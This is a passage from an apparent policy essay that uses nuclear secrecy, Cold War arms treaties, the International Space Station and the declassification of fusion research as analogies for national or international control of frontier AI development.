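The atomic case is harder to interpret because Congress imposed government ownership and secrecy in the same Act. But the secrecy came from fear of the technology, whoever owned it, and reached well beyond government property. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from interviews and public sources. It won a temporary ban but dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. The Restricted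 Data category also survived the 1954 Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies.

Ownership probably matters more for how long the restrictions last. Anthropic lost sales every day that its models were off, it could argue its case in public, and its customers could sue. The Atomic Energy Commission had no foreign customers to lose, and its members got into trouble for sharing too much. If Mythos had belonged to a national project, nobody abroad would have been using it, and a decision to keep it from the allies wouldn't have made the news. Someone would have had to persuade the government to grant access for the first time, whereas in June many people were demanding that it restore access.

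Secrecy is also harder to undo when it is written into law. Lutnick could undo his letter with another letter, but a president who wanted to share weapon designs with Britain in 1950 needed a majority in both houses of Congress. A national project could run on executive orders and contracts, but one the size of the USCC's proposal would need money from Congress, which might well attach secrecy rules to the funding.

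The comparison makes private ownership look somewhat better than it should. Eighteen days is a short test, and a software safeguard could fix the problem that worried officials, while no comparable fix existed for a bomb design. If a private model gave clear help with building a nuclear or biological weapon, Congress might pass a law as sweeping as the one in 1946. Companies also don't always resist restrictions. When Anthropic left the British institute out in September, it said the model was at first available only to organizations based in the United States and that it was working with the American government to widen access.

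Supporters of a national project could answer that Britain's trouble came from bad drafting, and that a well-written law could protect allies from the start. Later history partly supports them. Since 1958, Britain's access to American weapons work has rested on an Act of Congress and a published agreement, and in 2024 the two governments removed the agreement's expiry date. But Congress granted those terms only after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

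## Did the arms race close off agreement? From 1949 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet bomb test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly that had shaped the Baruch talks. The two countries spent nearly forty years adding to their arsenals, but they also signed agreements with each other. Those agreements are the best available test of whether a race between national programs prevents cooperation or only delays and narrows it.

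### Forty years of building

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 |
| 1957 | 6,444 | 660 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 |
| 1968 | 29,561 | roughly 9,000–10,000 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 |

The figures for 1949 and 1957 come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The later Soviet figures come from *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, except the 1968 one, which is interpolated between 1965 and 1975. The American figures from 1965 on are official Pentagon numbers, published in *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), while the Soviet figures are outside estimates. The earliest American figures are probably too high, since *Global Nuclear Stockpiles* also lists 110 warheads for 1948, when the real number was about 50.

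The American arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025) puts the world peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. States have built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, and *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris 2013) attributes 97 percent of them to the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia).

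The United States was far ahead for most of this period. The Soviet Union had about as many warheads in 1957 as the United States had six years earlier, and about as many in 1965 as the United States had eight years earlier. If a long lead were enough to get a rival to agree, it should have done so in these two decades. By comparison, American AI companies are thought to lead their Chinese rivals by months.

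### What the two sides agreed to

| Year | Agreement | US warheads for each Soviet one | What states shared or accepted | What each kept for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Atoms for Peace (an American offer) | 12 | Reactors, fuel and training | Weapons and the plants that made them |
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency | 10 | An agency to spread civilian uses and inspect them | Weapons, and any plant a state had not opened to inspection |
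| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 7 | An end to tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | about 3 | Inspection of states without bombs, civilian technology, a promise to negotiate disarmament | Five arsenals, with no compulsory inspection |
| 1972 | First strategic arms limits (SALT I) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | less than 2 | Caps on missile launchers and missile defenses | Bombers, new designs and the number of warheads |

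None of these agreements put any weapon under joint or international control, which the United States had proposed for all of them in 1946. But they show that an arms race need not prevent all agreement. Moscow and Washington signed at least one agreement in every decade after the 1940s, and Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* points out that they concluded many nuclear agreements during periods of intense distrust and even active conflict. In May 1972, Richard Nixon flew to Moscow to sign the arms limits two weeks after he had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet ships were using.

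### The price of easy terms

In a December 1953 speech, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for use in electricity, medicine and farming. The speech grew out of Operation Candor, a publicity effort run by C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare. Two days later, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much material as the Soviets and still improve its relative position.

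Moscow at first asked for a ban on using nuclear weapons before it would discuss the idea. Molotov also warned Dulles, correctly, that power reactors produce plutonium, so the plan would spread the means of making bombs. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations anyway, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. Its store of donated fuel stayed small because the countries selling reactors preferred to deal directly with their customers, and the agency became important for its inspections instead.

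The early international controls on nuclear material weren't strict. Sokolski, in *Early International Nuclear Controls*, traces this to the kind of war American officials feared. They expected a surprise attack with hundreds or thousands of bombs, so they wanted to stop a country from diverting enough material for a knockout blow, and worried much less about a few bombs. In March 1957 Harold Stassen, who handled disarmament for Eisenhower, said that a government might hide enough material from inspectors to make twenty, forty or even fifty large bombs. He thought this would have no terrible consequences, because the other nuclear powers could still deter that government from using them.

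India showed that even a smaller transfer of nuclear technology could help a country build a nuclear device. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water to run it, and India promised to use it peacefully. In 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. The British writer Leonard Beaton, whom Sokolski quotes, considered the whole program "one of the most inexplicable political fantasies in history".

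Sokolski, who runs an American nonproliferation group, is a severe critic of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, but his comparison of it with the Baruch Plan is useful. Baruch's controls were so tight that Moscow would never have accepted them. Eisenhower's were loose enough for Moscow to accept, but they allowed the small diversions of nuclear material that matter most to a country's neighbors. An agreement was therefore more likely after the arms race began, though it was also less valuable.

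Aschenbrenner and Amodei would share the benefits of AI much as Atoms for Peace shared nuclear technology, but AI's benefits are safer to share in this respect. A country that uses an American model over the internet can't divert it as India diverted plutonium, because the weights stay in the United States.

### Parity and the Cuban crisis

Critics of negotiating from strength can point out that the first limits on the two arsenals came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, and Moscow dismissed the idea. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a five-year freeze on missile launchers that left it with 1,618 land-based launchers to America's 1,054. The Americans had more warheads because they had started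 to put several on each missile.

A freeze preserves whatever balance exists when it starts, so a country that expects to catch up gives up that gain by agreeing to one. As an invented example, suppose the trailing country has 20 percent of the missiles and expects to have 50 percent in eight years. Suppose also that each side considers the expense and danger of racing as bad as losing 10 percentage points of its share. Racing is then worth 40 to the trailing country and a freeze is worth 20, so it refuses. Once it has 45 percent, a freeze is worth 45 and racing is still worth 40, so it accepts. The leader, which then has 55 percent, also expects 40 from racing, so it accepts too. In general, both sides will sign a freeze if each considers racing worse than losing the share that would otherwise change hands.

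As the trailing state catches up, the share left to change hands shrinks, and a frightening crisis makes racing look more dangerous. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was the most frightening of the Cold War, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had a direct teletype link between their capitals and a partial nuclear test ban.

By the same reasoning, the leader would be the one to refuse a freeze under Aschenbrenner's plan, because he expects it to be pulling away in AI when it makes its offer. A country that has 60 percent and expects 90 would get 80 from racing and 60 from a freeze. Washington would need another motive to stop, such as fear of losing control of its own systems.

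But parity doesn't explain most of the agreements in the table. The United States had about seven warheads for every Soviet one when it signed the test ban, and about three when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither agreement locked in the balance between the two countries. The test ban let both keep testing underground, where they went on to conduct most of their tests.

The Cuban missile crisis doesn't explain every agreement either, because some came before it. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded five years earlier. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to keep military bases and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica and to let each other inspect any station there, though neither had weapons on the continent to give up. Talks on a test ban began in 1958, and when they resumed after the crisis, the two sides still disagreed about inspections.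 The United States wanted at least seven visits a year to check suspicious tremors, and Khrushchev offered two or three. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

The crisis seems to have made both leaders want an agreement quickly, and they took the part that required the least trust. The agreement was still worth having because it ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed people around the world, but it did not slow the building of warheads.

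### A bargain between two owners

Supporters of national control can read the same history as a success. By the 1960s two governments held almost all the world's nuclear weapons, and each had considerable influence over its allies, so together they could write the rules for everyone else. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described the resulting system as collusion, in which two enemies cooperated to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

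The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear power as a country that tested a device before 1967, which covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire the bomb and accepts inspections. In return, it gets a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. India refused to sign the treaty, which it considered discriminatory.

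Washington and Moscow could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after the United States gave up a plan to share control of nuclear weapons with its allies. In the early 1960s it had proposed a NATO fleet that would carry American nuclear missiles and have crews from several countries, including West Germany. Washington meant to keep a veto over firing the missiles, but Moscow wouldn't accept a treaty that gave West Germans any role in controlling them. After President Johnson let the proposal lapse, the two governments presented identical draft treaties in August 1967.

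The Soviet objection to German sailors on missile ships complicates any plan to include allies first and rivals later. Belfield's idea of giving allies cryptographic keys to an American AI cluster would reassure Japan, but China might object to Japanese keys in the same way. The analogy isn't exact, because a key that can only stop a training run is less threatening than a ship full of missiles, but China would still have to believe that the keys could do nothing else.

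In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. In 2026 nine have it. The treaty deserves some of the credit for the lower number, but so do American promises to defend West Germany, Japan and others, and American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they began working toward a bomb. The cost and difficulty of making bomb material deterred many more countries. National control hadn't kept the number down before the treaty, since three more countries tested a bomb between 1952 and 1964.

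Aschenbrenner models his offer to the rest of the world, including China, on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Soviet Union helped write that treaty and kept its whole arsenal. The countries that gave something up had not yet built a bomb, and no country that has openly tested one has surrendered it. (South Africa secretly built six and took them apart, and three former Soviet republics gave up the warheads they had inherited.) The treaty is good evidence that two leading rivals can agree to restrain other countries, as the United States and China might do while both keeping frontier AI systems, but it's poor evidence that China would accept the position of Sweden or Brazil, which agreed not to build a bomb.

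### Treaties as a way of competing

Leaders can also sign arms control agreements to gain an advantage. The historian John Maurer argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger saw the arms talks of 1969 to 1972 this way. The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, while the United States had no plans to build more and Congress was reluctant to pay for them. A cap on launchers would therefore restrain Moscow more than Washington, and would leave the United States free to compete where it was ahead, with more accurate missiles, several warheads on each and better submarines. Eisenhower's diary entry about donating uranium shows a similar calculation.

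Warhead numbers after 1972 fit this account. The American arsenal grew from 26,516 warheads that year to 28,537 in 1974, according to *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, and the Soviet one doubled between 1975 and 1985. Kristensen and Norris note that arms control agreements have traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads and have not covered short-range weapons or those in storage.

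The large cuts came as the rivalry ended. Kristensen and colleagues date the vast majority of them to the 1990s. The American arsenal shrank by 5,300 warheads in the year to September 1992, after President George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most short-range nuclear weapons from service and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with cuts, neither waiting for a treaty. Pessimists can reasonably conclude that political change caused the cuts and treaties recorded them, much as Acheson had expected agreements to do.

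The Quincy Institute argues that arms limits repeatedly slowed and even halted a rival's weapons programs, and that narrow agreements with thorough checks let each government trust the other to comply. By capping missile defenses, the United States and the Soviet Union also removed one reason to build more missiles. Governments can reach agreements for selfish reasons, and an AI agreement might come about this way. Washington might want to cap data center construction because China can build power plants faster, while Beijing might want to limit something the Americans do better. The danger is that each side would leave its own strengths out of the deal and compete harder in those areas.

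### New START and the third power

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Its checks had broken down by 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and both governments stopped exchanging data.

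Moscow offered to keep the numerical limits for another year if Washington did the same, and said in October that it had received no answer. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which ran out in August. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the two countries have no arms control treaties, tacit understandings or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. Some Cold War accords on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings survive, including one from 1971, but they do not limit arsenals.

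The United States and Russia are near parity. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had 5,420 warheads at the start of 2026, counting retired ones, and the United States 5,042. Parity alone evidently isn't enough to sustain an agreement. The United States doesn't want to cap its forces while China expands, and insists that any new treaty include China. China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon has predicted that it will have about 1,000 by 2030. China has traditionally said that its smaller arsenal exempts it from limits, and a country that expects to catch up has the same reason to refuse them that Moscow had when it rejected Johnson's freeze in 1964. Russia wants the British and French arsenals counted.

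On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, declared that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals.

The limits that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, put on each other's arsenals lasted, with gaps, for about half a century and lapsed when China's arsenal began to matter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restrains everyone else, is still in force after 56 years, though its members failed to agree on a final document at their 2022 review conference and the five nuclear powers now show little of the restraint they promised. A deal on AI between Washington and Beijing could end much sooner than the arms limits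 did, because a third country can copy a stolen or published model much faster than China could build 600 warheads.

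## How rival space programs were merged into the International Space Station

Washington and Moscow merged their rival civilian space programs into one, whereas the arms control treaties left each in charge of its own weapons. Americans and Russians have lived together on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, and neither country's part of the station can run for long without the other's.

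### Kennedy's offer and a meeting in orbit

On 20 September 1963, a few weeks after the superpowers signed the test ban, Kennedy proposed a "joint expedition to the moon" to the UN General Assembly and asked why the first flight should be "a matter of national competition". Soviet foreign minister Gromyko, who had answered Baruch in 1946, called the speech "very good" (Merriman Smith, 1963, *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*), but Moscow never took up the offer.

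Before Kennedy proposed a joint Moon landing with the Soviets in September 1963, he had spent two years telling Americans that the United States should get there first. That July he told reporters that the Moon program mattered because the United States was a leading world power, according to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the later joint flight. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* describes a backlash to the proposal among his own supporters in Congress. In December, a month after his assassination, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint Moon landing with any other country without congressional consent. DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* quotes part of the restriction.

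Even a civilian program can be hard to share. Chessen and Martell recommend Apollo as the model for AGI, but Congress wouldn't let a president share Apollo's work while the race was on, because it had paid for the program to beat the Soviet Union.

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews spent two days visiting each other. The mission required much less of both countries than Kennedy's plan, because each flew its own craft and the Americans had already won the race to the Moon. The Moscow Times calls it "a one-off". When relations worsened, the programs separated again with little disruption, since neither had come to depend on the other.

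### Two stations and too little money

The Soviet Union launched the first space station in 1971 and began assembling a larger one, Mir, in 1986. It planned a successor, Mir-2, and built the shell of that station's core module in the 1980s.

In January 1984 President Reagan directed NASA to build a permanently occupied station within a decade and to invite other countries to join. NASA later named it Freedom. In 1988 Japan, Canada and nine European countries signed on, promising about $8 billion of hardware at their own expense. By 1993 Congress had given NASA $11.4 billion for Freedom. Most of that went on designing and redesigning it, and NASA had launched nothing, according to Marcia Smith (2005), in *Space Stations*, a report for Congress. She records NASA's changing estimates:

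| Estimate | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom, 1984 | $8 billion | Construction without launches, in 1984 dollars |
| Freedom, 1993 | $90 billion | Construction and 30 years of operation |
| Smaller redesign, September 1993 | $19.4 billion | Remaining construction, with Russia as a supplier only |
| Joint station, 1993 | $17.4 billion | Remaining construction, with Russia as a partner |
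| Joint station, 2000 | $24.1–26.4 billion | The same |

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress, put the full cost of Freedom even higher, at $118 billion. Members of Congress tried repeatedly to cancel the station, and in June 1993 it survived in the House by one vote, 216 to 215.

Russia had the opposite problem. It had a working station, spacecraft to supply it and years of experience with long flights, but state orders for rockets and missiles had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. The government could barely keep Mir flying, let alone finish Mir-2. Russian space officials were the first to suggest merging the two countries' programs, according to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001), an assessment that NASA commissioned from two research centers at George Washington University.

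### Rocket engines for India

Washington also feared that governments seeking weapons of mass destruction could hire unemployed Russian rocket engineers, a risk raised in American intelligence estimates. In 1992 the first Bush administration began buying Russian space technology, including an $8 million nuclear reactor for spacecraft. One official said of the Russians, "They're selling because they need the money" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Buy Once-Secret Russian Space Technology*).

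The most urgent case was a Russian contract to sell India advanced rocket engines and the technology to make them. The United States could accept the sale of the engines but not the technology, which it thought would violate the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among governments to limit exports that help other countries build missiles. In July 1993 Russia agreed to freeze the deal and renegotiate it. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the engines might bring in only $2 million or $3 million each without the technology. Vice President Al Gore then invited the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, to talks on space that the dispute had delayed.

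Russia claimed that changing the Indian contract would cost it $400 million. On 2 September Gore and Chernomyrdin announced that their countries would build a station together, that the United States would pay Russia $400 million over four years for space services, and that Russia would follow the missile-export rules. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station* quotes Mark Albrecht, who had run space policy under Bush, calling the deal "a radical departure" but adding that Washington might have canceled the station without it. Russia formally joined in December.

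The $400 million later grew to $473 million, and other contracts brought the total to about $800 million. That was less than 5 percent of what NASA expected to spend on construction. Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian space agency, said he would have liked four times the original sum (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Space Deal Fails to Satisfy Russia*).

### What Washington got for its money

The deal saved the station in Congress. The House had come within one vote of cancelling it, but a year later approved the version that included Russia by a margin of more than a hundred votes.

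Merging the programs didn't save money. NASA had promised that Russia's help would cut $2 billion from the station's cost, but GAO's *Space Station* (1994) found that other expenses would largely offset the savings. In 1998 a NASA official conceded that Russia's participation had added $1 billion to the cost. Russia delivered Zvezda, living quarters originally built for Mir-2, more than two years late because it was short of funds.

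The effect on missile exports is harder to judge. In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar brought together ten specialists on Russia and security, most of whom thought the station had helped. The Russian space agency had set up an export control department and trained factory staff to follow the rules. The Clinton administration had punished ten Russian organizations for providing technology to Iran, none of them a major station contractor, but firms with Western customers had less need of Iranian ones anyway. One participant considered the station "hardly significant" as a measure against proliferation, and another suspected that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger of a brain drain to attract dollars. A third pointed out that China's new crewed spacecraft, the Shenzhou, was clearly an upgraded Soyuz.

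In 2000 Congress barred NASA from paying Russia for station work unless the president certified that Russia was preventing transfers of weapons technology to Iran. Americans nearly lost their places aboard as a result, because by 2005 NASA could provide long-stay crews with a lifeboat only by paying Russia. Congress relaxed the law that year.

The station may have done more to open up the Russian program. Koptev's agency had taken civilian space work away from the military in what Logsdon and Millar's participants described as an immense bureaucratic struggle. The secretive, nationalistic industry came to depend on foreign partners, who visited its factories and inspected its hardware. But the agency and the Russian defense ministry were still planning satellites for joint civilian and military use, so some participants worried that American money might also support Russian weapons.

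### Separate modules, shared survival

The partners signed the station's main agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. It lists the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries, and it took effect in March 2001, according to the U.S. State Department's *Space Station*. Negotiators had to decide whether the station was legally one object or several, as Zhukov (1999) explains in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station*, and they chose several. Each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps "jurisdiction and control" over them and over its own citizens aboard, according to the agreement's text as published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency. A Russian module is therefore under Russian jurisdiction, much as a Russian ship is. NASA coordinates the station as a whole, and the partners settle common questions on joint boards.

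The first module, Zarya, went up in November 1998. Russia built and launched it, but the United States paid for it and owns it.

Congress had wanted Russia's part to "enhance and not enable" the station, but the station could not have worked without it. Russian engines and cargo ships raise the station's orbit, which would otherwise decay, and at first only the Russian module Zvezda could house a permanent crew. The American side supplies most of the electricity and the gyroscopes that normally keep the station pointing the right way. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, NASA grounded the rest of its fleet, and Russian spacecraft carried all crews and cargo for more than two years.

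The arrangement protects both countries because neither could seize the other's modules and run the station alone for long. MacAskill's plan to divide an AI model's weights among governments has a similar purpose. But a government that assembled a full copy of the weights could keep it, whereas a module is useful only in orbit with the rest of the station.

Mutual dependence didn't make the partners equal. In 2001 the second Bush administration controlled costs by shelving the American living module and a planned lifeboat, which limited the station's permanent crew to three instead of seven. This left few places for the Europeans, Japanese and Canadians, who had already built much of their hardware. In 2004 Bush limited American research aboard to work that would help send people to the Moon and Mars, and NASA planned to leave the station in 2017. The station agreement is a treaty for every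 other partner, but in the United States it is an executive agreement that the Senate never voted on. Later administrations and Congress extended the station's life, so the allies kept their laboratories, but their access always depended on American budgets.

### After Crimea and Ukraine

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. NASA had retired its shuttles in 2011 and was buying seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft for around $70 million each. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans could use a trampoline to reach the station, and threatened to end cooperation after 2020. Russia then agreed to continue until 2024.

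When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, SpaceX was already flying American astronauts, so NASA could have managed without Soyuz seats. Europe abandoned a joint Mars mission with Russia, and Moscow announced that it would leave the station after 2024. But that July, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to keep carrying each other's crew members without payment. At least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to operate their segments, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026), and swapping seats ensures this even if one side's spacecraft are grounded.

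In July 2026 Russia agreed to stay in the station program until 2030, two years longer than it had previously promised. Russia and the United States have also worked out a joint program to end the flights late that year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). A few weeks before the agreement, five of the seven people aboard sheltered in an American capsule while the other two prepared to repair an air leak in a Russian tunnel. NASA and the Russian agency disagree about how dangerous the leaks are, and because the tunnel is Russian, NASA couldn't order the repair it wanted.

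The station's retirement date may move again. A Senate committee approved a bill in March to keep the station until 2032, though Congress hadn't passed it by late October. That month the Russian government said it was discussing the same date with its partners, according to Коммерсантъ's *Работу МКС могут продлить до 2032 года* (2026). After that, the programs separate. Russia plans to launch the first module of its own station in 2028 (TASS's *Roscosmos, NASA define strategy for safe deorbiting of ISS*), and NASA has asked American companies to propose privately run stations, with bids due on 8 December. The two agencies' cooperation survived the war in Ukraine, and they have discussed common technical standards, but neither has proposed another joint station.

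### The partner NASA may not have

China was never part of the station. It adopted a plan for its own in 1992, the year before the American deal with Russia, and sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who objected to Chinese spying and human rights abuses, added a clause to NASA's funding law that forbids the agency to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorizes it. Congress has renewed versions of the clause since, and later ones allow exceptions if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology.

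The law can restrict more than its text requires. In 2013 a NASA center barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets around other stars, and several American astronomers said they would boycott it. NASA reversed the decision, saying that the law covered official representatives of China, not individual researchers.

China finished assembling its Tiangong station in 2022 and keeps a crew aboard. China's plan for the station was nearly twenty years older than the Wolf clause, but the clause removed any chance that NASA might offer China a reason to change course. The United States has worked with China on the fusion reactor ITER over the same years, so rivalry alone did not rule out joint projects.

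The same government agency, NASA, helped bring Russia into the International Space Station and kept China out, because the US government had different aims toward each. In 1993 it wanted to stabilize a weak Russia and save the expensive project. By 2011 China was growing stronger, and NASA didn't need its hardware. The Senate bill that would prolong the partnership with Russia also directs NASA to build a Moon base "so we can get there before the Chinese", according to a Senate Commerce Committee summary.

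### What an AI project could copy

Supporters of a national project can cite the station as a case where taking the lead first worked. The United States won the Moon race, outlasted its rival, and then offered it a partnership. Public ownership also helped, because NASA owned Freedom's design and Gore could agree to change it without buying out shareholders. The aerospace contractors expected to lose work to the Russians but were unlikely to lobby against the deal, probably because they could have lost the whole station.

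The American lead in space didn't bring down the Soviet Union, and no merger took place in the two decades between the last Moon landing and the Soviet collapse. The International Space Station is therefore evidence that two national programs can merge after a rivalry ends, but much weaker evidence that a merger could end one. NASA had also kept Freedom, its planned station, civilian and largely unclassified, so Russian engineers could work on it without Congress having to change a secrecy law like the one that shut Britain out of American nuclear work. A classified AI project would need to declassify much of its work before a rival's engineers could join.

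The shared project was also fairly harmless. Neither country stood to gain a decisive military advantage from a laboratory in orbit, and both kept their missiles and military satellites out of it. An AI equivalent might be a joint system for medical research, with each government keeping its more powerful models to itself. That could build useful contacts between the two countries' engineers, but it would not stop the dangerous race to build more powerful models.

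For its part, the United States wanted Russia's spacecraft, experience and restraint over missile exports, and Congress might have canceled the station without the deal. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States makes its offer to China once it has pulled far ahead, when it would probably need much less from China than it needed from Russia in 1993.

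## How classified fusion research became ITER

American and Soviet fusion researchers began working together while both countries were still adding to their nuclear arsenals. This was long before Washington and Moscow merged their space station programs, which happened only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The fusion collaboration led to ITER, an experimental reactor that the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union are building in southern France.

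Fusion power would use the large amount of energy released when the nuclei of light atoms, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, join together. The fuel must reach about 150 million degrees Celsius, too hot for any solid wall to hold, so most machines use magnetic fields to keep it in place.

### Three secret programs

The American fusion program began after Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astronomer, read a false report in 1951 that Argentina had achieved fusion and wondered how anyone could have done it. That May he took his own ideas for a reactor to the Atomic Energy Commission, according to OSTI's *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations*. The Commission funded the research and classified it under the code name Project Sherwood. Britain had classified its own fusion work in 1950, and the Soviet program began at about the same time.

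The American Institute of Physics traces all three programs to the development of the hydrogen bomb, which uses an uncontrolled fusion reaction. A working reactor would also have produced neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium for bombs. So governments had a military reason to keep the research secret, at least while they thought a reactor might work soon.

By the mid-1950s, people in the US fusion program were less sure that controlled fusion would work. At the temperatures fusion requires, the fuel becomes a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and the plasma kept escaping from the magnetic fields meant to hold it. The physicist Edward Teller raised the problem at an Atomic Energy Commission conference in 1954. In July 1955 the Commission declassified the existence of its fusion program but kept the research secret.

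### Kurchatov's lecture

In April 1956 the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin visited Britain and brought Igor Kurchatov, who had run the Soviet nuclear program since 1943. Kurchatov lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell, the center of British atomic research. According to ITER's *60 years ago*, he presented equations, photographs and results from six years of secret Soviet fusion research, and admitted that his team could not explain some of the results.

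The British physicists learned little new physics, but they found out that the Soviets had been working along the same lines and had run into the same problems. Western scientists were keen to respond, but many officials, especially in the United States, suspected a trick to get naive physicists to give away secrets.

ITER's account attributes Kurchatov's openness partly to the confidence the Soviets gained when the hydrogen bomb supposedly put them on an equal footing with Washington, although the United States still had roughly ten times as many warheads. Whatever the Soviet motive, the lecture made Western secrecy less useful, since there was little point in hiding research from Moscow that it had just described in public. By June, Project Sherwood had come "ever so slightly into the open", according to Time's *Science* (1956).

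### Why governments let go

That September the Atomic Energy Commission voted three to one to ask Britain to join it in declassifying basic fusion research. According to the commission's minutes, *Meeting No. 1228* (1956), Commissioner Harold Vance said the aim was to get more scientists working on the problem, which would raise the chance of a major discovery or shorten the time to a working reactor.

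The dissenter was the chairman, Lewis Strauss, who had opposed sending isotopes abroad nine years earlier. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, pointed out that the Smyth Report had released the basic theory of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, while the working technology stayed secret. He believed publishing the theory had improved the American process. Strauss answered that the Russians had probably used the same information to build their own process, so he wasn't certain publishing it had been desirable.

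The majority proposed to publish basic research but keep secret any technology that turned out to be critical to building a reactor, and to go no further if Britain refused those terms. They could be this open because nobody was close to a working reactor in 1956. If someone had been, the same commissioners might have kept the reactor's most important parts classified.

The Commission also didn't need a new law, because it could already release information it judged safe. It planned to tell Congress by letter. Sharing bomb designs with Britain, by contrast, had to wait for Congress to change the Atomic Energy Act.

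In January 1958 British scientists announced at Harwell that their machine, ZETA, had probably produced fusion. John Cockcroft, who headed the program, was cautious at first, but reporters pressed him until he said he was "90 percent certain". Spitzer doubted the result, and Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet experiments, was harsher. Less than four months later the British conceded that plasma instabilities had produced the neutrons they had detected. ITER's *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy* treats the embarrassment as proof that the field needed outside criticism. The episode was a good argument for openness, but it came sixteen months after the American vote, so it can't have started declassification.

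On 30 August 1958 the United States and Britain announced that they were completely declassifying their fusion programs. In a statement quoted in the Press' *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958), they warned that useful power "may still require many years' sustained effort". At a United Nations conference in Geneva in September, American, British and Soviet scientists published and compared their work. OSTI's chronology credits the opening to prominent scientists abroad and to a growing understanding that the research would not soon produce a weapon.

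### The fusion research that stayed secret

Laser fusion research shows how much the military connection mattered. Instead of using magnets, scientists can crush a tiny pellet of fuel with lasers, which imitates a hydrogen bomb on a small scale. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a classified laser fusion program in 1963, five years after the Geneva conference, according to Science for the People, a magazine by politically active scientists.

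Secrecy also hindered a private company. When KMS Fusion proposed a similar approach in 1969, its founders didn't know that government laboratories were already working on it, and the laboratories then campaigned against the company.

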